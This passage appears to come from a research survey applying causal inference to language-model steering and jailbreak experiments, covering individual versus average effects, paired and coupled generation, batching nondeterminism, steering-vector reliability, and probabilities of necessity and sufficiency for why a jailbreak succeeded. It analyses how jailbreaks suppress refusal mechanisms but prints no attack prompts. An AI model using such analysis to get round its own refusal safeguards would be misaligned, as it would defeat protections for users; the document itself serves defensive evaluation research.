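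Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, constructs a case where the average hides almost everything. Each unit has a feature $x$ that the researcher records and a feature $z$ that the researcher does not. The individual effect depends on both:

$$\tau_u = 1 + x_u + z_u.$$

The unrecorded feature varies three times as much as the recorded one, and the two have a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging over $z$ gives a conditional average effect of

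$$\tau(x) = 1 + x(1 + 3\rho).$$

If $\rho = -1/3$, this equals 1 for every value of $x$. A researcher comparing groups would find no variation in the average effect, however much data they had. But the individual effects have a standard deviation of about 2.8, so roughly 36% of units have a negative effect even when the conditional average is correctly estimated as positive.

Holland suggests checking whether an effect is constant by dividing the population into groups and comparing their average effects. If the averages differ, the effect is not constant. If they are the same, Holland says that a constant effect may be plausible, but Vegetabile's example shows that the effects can still vary widely within every group.

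Different groupings can also give contradictory effects for the same unit. In another of Vegetabile's examples, the individual effect is $x_1^2 - x_2^2 + z^2 + 1$, where the three features are independent and standard normal. Grouping by the first feature gives an average effect of $x_1^2 + 1$, which is always positive, while grouping by the second gives $3 - x_2^2$, which is negative when $|x_2| > \sqrt{3}$. For a unit with $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 2$ and $z = 0$, the actual effect is +1, but the first grouping gives +5 and the second gives −1.

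Steering could raise refusal on average among Zulu prompts and lower it among role-play prompts. A Zulu role-play prompt belongs to both groups, and even if both averages were accurate, neither would be enough to infer how steering affects that prompt.

### Running the same prompt twice

Researchers can often observe both potential outcomes for a language model. Holland's scientific solution requires that the response does not depend on when the test takes place and that the first test does not change the unit. A model with fixed weights meets both conditions well. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that current models are stateless, so nothing carries over from one run to the next unless someone puts it in the prompt.

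Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token, a paired run gives both $Y_u(0)$ and $Y_u(1)$, and therefore the individual effect. The researcher can then count how many prompts fall into each of the four response types. Bounds are then unnecessary for the tested prompts, but estimates for a larger population still have sampling error.

A study that runs the same prompts with and without an intervention already has this information, but reporting only the two refusal rates leaves it out. For the 159 requests above, also reporting how many got a harmful answer only under the system prompt would show how many results changed. A list of those requests would let other researchers look for what they have in common.

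The individual effect is specific to the prompt, model, system prompt and strength of the intervention. Changing a few words of the prompt creates a different unit, whose effect may differ. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed the name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model continue with the same random draws. The new story followed the original for a while, then diverged, ending happily instead of sadly.

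### When identical runs give different answers

Greedy decoding removes random sampling, but repeated runs can still differ. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests through four models, five times each with greedy decoding. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text all five times for 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Most of the differences did not affect the label (refusal, partial answer or full answer), but it changed at least once for 4.9% to 12.0% of requests, depending on the model. Two runs, as in a paired experiment, would disagree less often than five, but some of the measured effects could still be spurious.

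Part of this variation came from the classifier, which ran with random sampling turned on. Larsen found 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 7B had produced five identical answers, and the classifier labeled the answers inconsistently for nine of these requests. Reusing the label whenever the two answers in a pair are identical would eliminate this type of error.

The rest probably comes from how the hardware does arithmetic. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Software that processes several prompts together in a batch chooses the order according to the batch's size. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered one prompt alone and in several batches. In a batch of eight copies, its answer diverged from the one it gave alone at the 58th token, while the other batches matched. *The Token Not Taken*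 (2026) explains that the batch on a public server depends on what other users are sending at the time.

Causal inference normally assumes that treating one unit does not affect another's outcome. Batching can violate this assumption, because a prompt's answer may depend on how many other prompts the software is processing. Fixing the random seed does not remove this dependence, since greedy decoding doesn't use random numbers to choose tokens.

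The differences are very small, so they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the top token at 32,640 positions when a small Qwen model processed texts alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 positions. At each of these, the scores of the two leading tokens had been within 0.05 of each other, a gap found at only 4.3% of all positions. Running the texts alone a second time produced no changes.

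These results suggest some precautions for paired runs. Researchers can process each prompt by itself, or keep the batch the same in both conditions, and repeat the run without the intervention as a control. They can also use 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changes in the top token at 32 bits, which took about twice as much memory and computation. A control on a few prompts of one length may not be enough, because in one of their tests batching affected texts of 384 tokens but not texts of 512.

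Another check is to look at the first token where the two answers differ. If each run's top token was well ahead of the runner-up, rounding is unlikely to have caused the difference. If the top two tokens were nearly tied, the intervention may have had little to do with it.

### Individual effects under random sampling

Chat models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. Larsen found that, without any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B's label changed at least once across five runs at a temperature of 1.0 for 23.6% of requests. The difference between a single run with an intervention and a single run without it, each with separate random draws, therefore reflects both the effect of the intervention and chance.

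One solution is to define the individual effect as a difference in probabilities. If the model refuses a particular jailbreak 30% of the time without steering and 80% of the time with it, the effect on that prompt is +50 percentage points. This effect can be estimated by running the same prompt repeatedly, and a standard error of five points takes about 148 runs in each condition. The first-token score gives a probability without repeated runs, but it has the weaknesses already described for answers that start like refusals.

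A difference in probabilities does not show what steering would have done to one particular answer. To ask that, the researcher has to keep the luck of the draw the same in both runs. Chatzi and colleagues do this by separating the randomness from the rest of the computation. For every possible token $t$, they draw a random number $U_t$ from a fixed distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, and choose the token with the highest total:

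$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_t \,\big(\log p_t + U_t\big).$$

This selects each token with its usual probability $p_t$, but once the values of $U_t$ are fixed, the choice is deterministic. The researcher can then reuse those values with the intervention in place.

Suppose for simplicity that the model's answer is one token, either "refuse" or "comply", and that steering raises the probability of refusal from 0.3 to 0.8. The model refuses if the random number for "refuse" minus the one for "comply" is at least some threshold. This threshold is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ without steering and $\log(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.39$ with it. Because steering lowers the threshold, it changes the answer from compliance to refusal in 50% of draws and never from refusal to compliance.

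With separate draws, the unsteered run would refuse and the steered run would comply in $0.3 \times 0.2 = 6\%$ of pairs, which could wrongly suggest that steering sometimes causes compliance. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, prove the general version of this result for choices between two tokens. They compare different models, but the reasoning also applies to one model with and without steering.

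Sharing the draws leaves the average difference unchanged and usually reduces the number of runs needed to estimate it. In this example, a standard error of five points takes 100 pairs of runs instead of 148. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples when comparing very similar models, but the advantage disappeared when the models were very different. Sharing the draws may therefore help less with a strong intervention than with a mild one. For two runs on the same prompt, using the same random seed is enough. Chatzi and colleagues also restart generation from the middle of an edited answer, where the seed alone does not line up the draws, so they save the state of the random number generator at every token.

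The answer from shared draws depends on how the sampler works, unlike the difference in probabilities. For example, suppose a sampler draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1. Without steering, the model refuses if the number is below 0.3. With steering, it refuses if the number is above 0.2. The refusal probabilities are still 30% and 80%, but steering now turns a refusal into compliance on every draw below 0.2, which reaches the 20% upper bound within a single prompt.

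This sampler is contrived, but it illustrates that the probabilities alone do not determine what would have happened to a particular answer. Chatzi and colleagues make this point, as do Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. Both groups use the Gumbel method partly because it tends to keep the original token unless the intervention makes another one relatively more likely. That choice is reasonable, but other samplers are possible, so researchers who report individual effects from shared draws should say which one they used.

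Ravfogel and colleagues also handle answers that were recorded without their random numbers, such as a jailbreak found in a log. Their algorithm draws random numbers that are consistent with the recorded text and reuses them in the modified model. In one experiment, they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned the Louvre and Paris. The regenerated sentence placed the museum in Rome in 54.6% of cases and still mentioned Paris in the rest.

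This kind of reconstruction is biased toward the original wording. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that it always raises the probability of the token the model originally produced. If a recorded refusal began with "I", the reconstructed answer is more likely to begin with "I" too, even if it goes on to comply.

### What a paired run cannot show

A paired run measures the effect of the researcher's intervention, but it does not show how the attack worked. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activity along the refusal direction exceeds a threshold of 3, and a plain harmful request produces activity of 4. One jailbreak gets an answer by lowering the activity to 1. Another leaves the activity at 4 and gets an answer by interfering with a later step, which raises the threshold to 5.

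Now the researcher adds 3 units of activity along the refusal direction. The first jailbreak rises to 4, above its threshold of 3, and the second rises to 7, above its threshold of 5. The model refuses both, so each prompt has an individual effect of +1. This effect doesn't show that steering restored what the attack had removed, because that happened only in the first jailbreak. The second attack had not changed activity along the refusal direction, and steering overcame it by raising that activity above its normal level.

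Recording the activity would distinguish these two cases. It would not be enough to identify the cause when a jailbreak both lowers the activity and raises the threshold, since either change alone might have been sufficient. Statisticians study whether one event was responsible for another under the heading of probability of causation. Answering such questions takes further interventions on the routes through which the attack might work.

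## How much one intervention's effect varies between prompts

Steering adds the same vector to every prompt, but its effect can differ between prompts in size and even in sign. Researchers can measure this spread with paired runs, but they have measured it mostly for behaviours other than refusal, such as an assistant's stated personality or its willingness to accept changes to its goals.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

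Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to report how steering effects vary between examples, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets, most of them made up of questions that a language model had written to test for one trait. Each question has two answers, one of which shows the trait. The researchers appended each answer to the question, recorded the activation at the answer's token, and averaged the difference between the two activations over the dataset. This gave one vector per dataset, much as the difference-in-means method gives one refusal direction per model.

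They then steered Llama-2 7B and Qwen-1.5 14B on new questions from the same datasets. They ran each question at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the vector, scored each run by the log-odds of the trait answer over the other answer, and fitted a straight line to the seven scores. The slope measures how well the vector works on that question, and a negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait.

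Slopes varied widely in every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the questions had negative slopes. The slopes formed one cluster in some datasets and two in others, sometimes with one cluster below zero. In the datasets with two clusters, a typical value described few of the questions.

In some datasets, much of this variation came from the answer format. The vector worked better when the trait answer had a particular label, A or B, or when it was "Yes" instead of "No". This differs from a model simply preferring to answer A, which would be present with and without steering and so cancel out of the effect.

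The label on the trait answer can reverse a vector's effect. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of the trait answer and 1.5 to the log-odds of answering A. The total effect on the log-odds of the trait answer is +2.5 when that answer is labeled A and −0.5 when it is labeled B. With equal numbers of each, the average is +1, but half of the questions move away from the trait answer, even though the vector does the same two things every time. The label is an effect modifier, and grouping the questions by label would explain all of the variation.

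Tan and colleagues balanced the labels when they computed the vectors, which should have removed any push towards A or B. The bias remained, and they could not fully explain why. In many real datasets, most of the variation in the vectors' effect between prompts was unrelated to the labels.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran a similar test on Llama-2 7B with 36 of these datasets. They built each vector in seven ways, for example with or without instructions and worked examples in the prompt, and compared the log-odds on each test question with and without steering. All seven methods had a positive effect on average, but steering moved the log-odds opposite to the intended direction on 29% to 43% of the questions, depending on the method. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

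These percentages count every negative shift, however small, so the share of questions on which steering changed the answer for the worse must be lower. But a vector unrelated to the trait should move about half of the questions the wrong way, and 43% is not much better than that.

### Which behaviours steer reliably

Braun and colleagues found that they could partly predict a dataset's reliability from the activations used to build its vector. One predictor was directional agreement, the cosine similarity between each question's own difference vector and the average. The other was how well the vector separates activations for trait answers from activations for the other answers. They measured this by projecting both groups onto the vector and computing

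$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}.$$

Here the trait answers have mean $\mu_+$ and standard deviation $\sigma_+$, and the other answers have $\mu_-$ and $\sigma_-$. If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, then $d' = 4$ and the groups hardly overlap. Raising both standard deviations to 2 lowers $d'$ to 1, and the groups overlap heavily. Datasets with higher agreement or better separation had larger average effects and fewer questions where the effect went the wrong way.

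A longer follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), suggests that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. How the vector is built seems to matter less. The seven methods gave vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Tan and colleagues also found that the datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen (rank correlation 0.77).

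*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) makes a similar prediction for 24 families of concepts, using a measure that requires no steering. All of these predictors apply to a whole dataset or concept. They can identify a behaviour for which steering will work badly on many prompts, but not which prompts.

### Splitting the variation into parts

An analysis of variance divides the variation in a set of measurements between the factors that might account for it. Suppose a researcher measures something for two questions, each with two prompt templates:

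| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Question 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The overall mean is 4. The question means are 2 above and below it, and the template means are 1 above and below it. If these effects only added up, Question 1 with Template 1 would score $4 + 2 - 1 = 5$. It actually scores 6, and the extra 1 is the interaction, which arises because the template makes no difference for Question 1 but a large difference for Question 2. Squaring each part and summing over the four cells gives 16 for the question, 4 for the template and 4 for the interaction. These add up to the total variation of 24, so the question accounts for 67% and the other two for 17% each.

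In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied this method to rank-1 steering, which is steering with a single vector. They studied 20 concepts in three models with 2 billion to 70 billion weights. For each concept, they wrote a definition and had GPT-5 use it to generate five pairs of instructions, each with one instruction to show the concept and one not to show it. They combined each pair with 100 questions and, for each question, took the difference between the activations for the two answers. This gave 500 difference vectors per concept at each layer, which they scaled to length one so that only direction counted.

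With vectors, the arithmetic is the same except that squared lengths replace squared numbers. If $v_{pq}$ is the vector for template $p$ and question $q$, then

$$v_{pq} = \mu + a_p + b_q + c_{pq},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_p$ the template effect, $b_q$ the question effect and $c_{pq}$ the interaction. On average, the question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, the interaction for another 42% and the template for 16%. The shares were similar in all three models.

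With 100 questions, the question would account for a good deal of the variation by chance alone. If the 500 vectors varied purely at random, the expected shares would be about 20% for the question, 1% for the template and 79% for the interaction. The question's actual share of 42% is about twice what chance would give, which is good evidence that different questions require different directions. The interaction is harder to interpret because there was only one vector for each combination of template and question, so a real interaction cannot be told apart from the quirks of a particular pair of answers. The shares would also change with a more varied set of templates or questions.

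This analysis describes the directions that go into the average, not how steering affects the answers. The two are only moderately related. Across the 60 combinations of model and concept, the question's share had a rank correlation of −0.40 with the best steering score Robertson and colleagues found. When they steered along the direction in which the questions differed most, the score fell by an average of 18.8 points out of 100 across eight concepts in one model. That direction was nearly perpendicular to the averaged vector, so it captured how the questions differed rather than the concept.

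### Predicting the effect on one prompt

If the direction of a prompt's difference vector determined how the prompt responds to steering, prompts with similar difference vectors should respond similarly. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 concepts in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. They computed a difference vector for each test prompt by comparing the original prompt with a version that called for the concept. They then steered the model with an averaged vector and recorded the strength at which the concept first appeared in the answer.

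For pairs of prompts, they compared the similarity of the difference vectors with the gap between these strengths. If similar vectors meant similar responses, the correlation would be clearly negative, but in Gemma 2B it was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, notes that a check on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 0.019, and takes the result as a reason to study averages instead of single prompts.

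Gao and colleagues explain this by noting that different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference vector. In two dimensions, for example, the vector $(1, 1)$ could come from equal amounts of one concept along $(1, 0)$ and another along $(0, 1)$, or from a third concept along the diagonal. Steering could help in one case and hinder in the other, and one could not tell from the difference vector which case applied. They prove that the difference vector and the steering vector together are not always enough to predict the outcome. The proof leaves open whether other information about the prompt would be enough.

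Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, had more success by waiting until steering had begun. They steered three models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts at many strengths, and sorted about 1.4 million answers by whether they lacked the concept, expressed it coherently, or no longer made sense. They used a classifier to predict which outcome each answer would have, based on the difference between activations with and without steering over its first few tokens. The classifier's macro-F1, a score that weights the three outcomes equally and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.8 for new combinations of prompt and concept when the concept had appeared in training, and about 0.7 for new concepts.

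Some of this accuracy probably comes from detecting when the vector is too strong, since incoherent answers were the easiest to predict. The classifier misclassified 20% to 37% of successful answers as lacking the concept. Fan and colleagues found that outcomes varied less between prompts than between concepts, but all 50 prompts came from one collection of everyday instructions.

The two results are compatible because Gao and colleagues used information available before steering, while Fan and colleagues observed the model's early response to it. A researcher using Fan and colleagues' method would have to steer the model on each jailbreak for at least a few tokens before predicting whether the vector will stop it.

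It may also be possible to check whether steering worked after an answer is finished. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) runs the unsteered model on a steered answer and projects the activation onto the line between the two group means. In Gemma 2 9B, this projection separated successes from failures for a dataset with high $d'$, but the two overlapped substantially for a dataset with low $d'$. The geometry of the dataset therefore affects how informative a measurement on a single answer can be.

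### The same shift can look like different effects

How much effects vary also depends on the scale used to measure them. If steering adds a constant $\delta$ to the log-odds of refusal, a prompt with refusal probability $p$ ends up with

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \delta\right)}}.$$

With $\delta = 2$, four prompts would respond as follows:

| Log-odds before | Refusal probability before | Refusal probability after | Change |
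|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2% | 1.8% | +1.6 points |
| −2 | 12% | 50% | +38 points |
| −1 | 27% | 73% | +46 points |
| +2 | 88% | 98% | +10 points |

The intervention shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt, but the change in probability ranges from 1.6 to 46 percentage points. The change is largest for the prompt that goes from 27% to 73%, passing 50% halfway through its shift in log-odds. It is smallest for prompts where the model was already almost certain to refuse or to answer.

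The differences between prompts become even sharper when we record only whether the model refuses. If the model refuses whenever the log-odds of refusal are above zero, adding 2 changes the result only for prompts that started between −2 and 0. The model refuses some prompts with or without the vector, refuses some only with it, and never refuses the rest, which covers three of the four response types. A researcher might conclude that the vector acts through a mechanism that only some prompts share, even though the prompts differ only in their starting log-odds.

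The same change in probability can also correspond to different changes in log-odds. If an intervention raises one prompt from 50% to 60% and another from 88% to 98%, both rise by 10 percentage points, but the log-odds rise by about 0.4 for the first and about 1.9 for the second.

Probability is the more useful scale for someone deploying a defence, who cares about how often the model gives a harmful answer. For questions about mechanism, log-odds are usually the better choice. Tan and colleagues chose them because they are likely to be closer to a linear function of the activations. Even so, a fixed vector may not shift the log-odds of every prompt equally, because the later layers can respond differently to the same addition.

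Pinto's experiments show that the problem of scale also affects refusal. They compare the effect of the same refusal vector in an ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the prompt also describes tools and how to use them. A common measure divides the effect in one setting by the effect in the other. Depending on the vector's strength, this ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama 3.1 8B and from about 10 down to 0.84 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the vector seemed more effective in the agent setting at some strengths and less effective at others.

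This can happen when two S-shaped curves have slightly different positions. Reaching half of the full effect in Llama took a strength of about 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in the agent setting. At low strengths, the chat curve has begun to rise while the agent curve is still nearly flat, so the ratio is tiny. At high strengths, both curves are near the top and the ratio is close to 1. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives an S-shaped curve in a simplified model, with a sideways shift that depends on the context. Its experiments on generated text agreed with the prediction more often than not. In Pinto's data, a sideways shift fitted better than a change in height in all five cases, but a shift alone did not fully describe three of them.

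A change of scale cannot explain effects with opposite signs, because steering that lowers the log-odds of refusal also lowers its probability. Tan et al. and Braun et al. found shifts opposite to the intended direction, and these are therefore reversals on both scales. The example with the A and B labels shows that such reversals need not mean the model processes the prompts through different mechanisms.

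Too much strength can also undo an effect. In one of Pinto's tests, on OLMo 2 7B in the agent setting, the measured increase in refusal reached 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, where only two of 200 answers were still coherent. If answers to different prompts become incoherent at different strengths, a fixed strength could work well on one prompt and ruin the answer to another.

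### How far the findings apply to refusal

Of these studies, only Pinto's steers refusal, and it compares average effects in two settings rather than measuring the spread across prompts. The multiple-choice studies cover personality traits and attitudes. Robertson and colleagues steered towards concepts such as humour, flattery and nautical language, and Fan and colleagues used concepts including emojis and personas. The figure of 29% to 43% therefore does not estimate how often a refusal vector would make a model less likely to refuse.

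For plain requests, the true figure may well be much lower. Harmful and harmless requests are far apart along the refusal direction, and the behaviours that Braun and colleagues steered most reliably had this kind of separation. Labunets found that the difference vectors for individual harmful requests were fairly concentrated. But refusal also depends on context, as the large effect of Llama-2's system prompt on ablation showed.

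The effect is more likely to vary among jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues found that jailbreaks varied more in their similarity to the refusal direction, and a vector computed from plain requests is applied here to prompts unlike the ones it came from. Tan and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged a trait. Vectors mostly still worked, but tended to work less well when the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the two settings, though the correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). Successful jailbreaks differ from plain harmful requests in this way, because the model answers them instead of refusing.

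The bias towards particular answer labels may have a counterpart in refusal experiments. A vector that makes the model more likely to begin with "I" could raise the first-token refusal score even on prompts the model goes on to answer. Comparing that score with the full answers, prompt by prompt, would show whether the format accounts for some of the variation.

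## Why a particular attack succeeded

Steering experiments measure how a model's answers change when a researcher intervenes. To explain a successful jailbreak, the researcher has to work out what produced an answer the model has already given. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, argue that these are separate problems that need different methods.

### Effects of causes and causes of effects

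Their main example is a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, had given them diabetes. If a patient called Juanita is deciding whether to take the drug, she needs to know how likely she is to develop diabetes with it and without it. This is a question about the effects of a cause, and a good clinical trial can estimate both probabilities. If she has already taken the drug for three years and has diabetes, a court has to decide whether the drug was responsible, which is a question about the cause of an effect.

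Courts sometimes apply a "but for" test by asking whether Juanita would have developed diabetes without the drug. As with any individual effect, the answer depends on the alternative. She might have stayed healthy without the drug but still developed diabetes on 40 mg a day instead of 80.

Someone choosing a defence against jailbreaks needs to know the effects of causes, while someone explaining why a particular jailbreak worked needs to know the cause of an effect. A jailbreak is by definition a prompt whose plain version the model refuses, so it is already known that the attack as a whole passes the but-for test when compared with the plain request. Finding out which part of the attack was necessary and what it changed inside the model is harder.

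### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Sometimes the only evidence is a pair of rates, such as how often a model complied with and without an attack. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how much these rates reveal about individual cases. Let $X = 1$ if the prompt contains the attack. In this section $Y = 1$ means that the model complies, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are its responses to the same request with and without the attack. Tian and Pearl define three quantities:

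$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(0) = 0 \mid X = 1, Y = 1\big),$$
$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(1) = 1 \mid X = 0, Y = 0\big),$$
$$\mathrm{PNS} = P\big(Y(1) = 1,\, Y(0) = 0\big).$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the model would have refused a request without the attack, given that it complied with the attack. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the attack would have made the model comply, given that it refused without the attack. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all requests on which the attack turns refusal into compliance.

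Let RR be the rate of compliance with the attack divided by the rate without it. If the attacked and unattacked requests are comparable, then

$$\mathrm{PN} \ge 1 - \frac{1}{\mathrm{RR}}.$$

Suppose a model complies with 60% of requests with an attack and 10% without it. RR is 6, so the probability of necessity is at least $1 - 1/6$, or about 83%. Out of 100 requests, 60 succeed with the attack, and at most 10 of those would have succeeded without it, so the attack was necessary for at least 50 of the 60. It could have been necessary for all 60, if the model refuses with the attack the 10 requests it complies with otherwise. By the same reasoning, the probability of sufficiency is between 56% and 67%, because the attack would work on 50 to 60 of the 90 requests that the model refuses without it.

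The remaining uncertainty is about how often the attack makes the model refuse a request it would otherwise have answered. If this never happens, an assumption called monotonicity, the probability of necessity is exactly 83%. Monotonicity can fail for jailbreaks, because a strange suffix might make the model refuse a borderline request.

The two rates also need to come from comparable requests. Suppose they come from a log of user conversations, and attackers use the attack only on requests that the model is especially likely to refuse. Without the attack, those requests might have succeeded only 2% of the time instead of 10%, and the lower bound would be $1 - 0.02/0.6$, or about 97%. Running the same requests with and without the attack avoids this problem.

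A low risk ratio (RR) is not evidence that the attack was unnecessary. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2018) gives an example in which 30% of headaches disappear within half an hour with aspirin and 12% without it. RR is 2.5, so there is at least a 60% chance that aspirin cured someone who took it and recovered. When RR is below 2, the lower bound is below 50%, but the true probability may be much higher. For example, if an attack raises compliance from 20% to 30%, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

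A paired run under greedy decoding replaces these bounds with a direct observation. Under random sampling, some ambiguity remains even for one prompt. Suppose the attack raises the chance of compliance on a single request from 10% to 60%, and the model complies. If the two runs share their random draws, as described earlier for a choice between two tokens, every draw that produces compliance without the attack also produces it with the attack, and the probability of necessity is 83%. If the draws are independent, the run without the attack refuses 90% of the time regardless of the other run's outcome, so the probability is 90%. Dawid and Musio call the choice of what to hold fixed between the two cases "a matter of imagination rather than science", and say that it should suit the problem at hand.

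### How a mediator changes the bounds

Information about what happens between the attack and the answer can narrow the range. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, study complete mediators, which carry the whole effect of the cause. Suppose the mediator is a drop in activity along the refusal direction below some level, and that researchers have established the following:

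- The drop never occurs without the attack, and occurs on five out of nine requests with it.
- The model always complies when the drop occurs, and complies with 10% of requests when it does not.

The overall rates are still 60% with the attack ($5/9 + 4/9 \times 0.1$) and 10% without it, but the researcher can now say more about a particular jailbreak. If the model complied and the activity dropped, there is a 90% chance that the attack was necessary, because the model would have complied with 10% of such requests anyway. If the model complied and the activity did not drop, the chance is zero, because the attack can work only by lowering the activity. If the researcher never recorded the activity for this jailbreak, the chance is 83%, whereas before it could have been anywhere from 83% to 100%.

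Dawid and colleagues prove that knowing how a mediator works, without observing it in the case at hand, can reduce the upper bound but never changes the lower one. Observing the mediator can raise the lower bound. With rates of 60% and 10%, however, no complete mediator can raise it above 90%, even if the researcher observes many steps between the attack and the answer and they all fit the explanation. A single observation that doesn't fit can bring the probability down to zero, so mediators are better for ruling out an explanation than for proving one.

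An attack may also work partly through routes that bypass the mediator. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017) derives bounds for this case, but they require that nothing confounds the relationships between the cause, the mediator and the outcome. Confounding between the mediator and the outcome is a particular risk for jailbreaks. For example, blunt wording could keep activity along the refusal direction high and also make the model refuse for other reasons, so the activity would look more important than it is.

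*Mediated probabilities of causation* (2024) shows that when a cause can act through several routes, the probability that it worked through a particular mediator cannot exceed the probability that it changed that mediator. So if a jailbreak leaves activity along the refusal direction exactly as it was on the plain request, it did not succeed by suppressing that activity. But a jailbreak can also suppress the activity and succeed for another reason.

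### Two routes to the same answer

Researchers can change a model's internal activity as well as record it, but the result of an intervention can mislead. Suppose a model has two internal signals, $a$ and $b$, and refuses whenever $a + b$ exceeds 1. Signal $a$ could be activity along the refusal direction, and $b$ some other sign of a harmful request. A plain harmful request has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$, so the sum is 1.4 and the model refuses. The table shows four attacks that bring the sum below 1, and what happens when a researcher intervenes on each.

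| What the attack lowers | $a$ | $b$ | Sum | Add 0.7 to $a$ | Return $a$ to 0.8 | Return $b$ to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only $a$ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.4, refuses | 1.4, refuses | 0.7, complies |
| Only $b$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5, refuses | 0.8, complies | 1.4, refuses |
| Both, by a lot | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1, refuses | 0.9, complies | 0.9, complies |
| Both, by a little | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6, refuses | 1.2, refuses | 1.1, refuses |

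Adding 0.7 to $a$ is like steering with a fixed vector, and it restores refusal every time. It works even on the attack that lowered only $b$, where it raises $a$ to 1.5, almost twice its value on the plain request. As in the earlier example with two thresholds, successful steering doesn't show which variable the attack changed. Resetting $a$ to its value on the plain request is like activation patching, and it has no effect when the attack didn't change $a$.

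*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) found the same kind of gap in real models, though on tasks unrelated to refusal. A Qwen model changed words from present to past tense, and a Llama model translated English into Spanish. The prompts contained worked examples, and in one version the researchers shuffled the answers among the examples so they no longer demonstrated the task. They then tried to restore the correct output on the shuffled prompts. As a reference, they copied the final token's activations from the unshuffled prompt into the shuffled one, at one layer and every later layer.

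Copying the activation at only the first of these layers had almost no effect in either model. Adding a steering vector there produced 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations on the two prompts. When the researchers shrank them to that length, they produced less than 2% of the reference effect. This shows that steering can change an answer without recreating the state the model normally uses. The experiment covers only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so it doesn't show how common this is.

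Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that did change such a state. They trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one, then edited the activation at a written state to encode a different state, without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% or 91% of cases, depending on the set of moves, compared with about 2% for edits in unrelated directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match. A similar test for refusal would need to show that later layers use the restored activity as they do in an ordinary refusal. A refusal in the output would not show this, since a large vector could produce one in other ways.

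Successful edits are also poor evidence of where a model stores something. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) compares the best possible edits at attention heads that seemed to control truthfulness with the best possible edits at 16 randomly chosen heads. The edits at the random heads often worked just as well.

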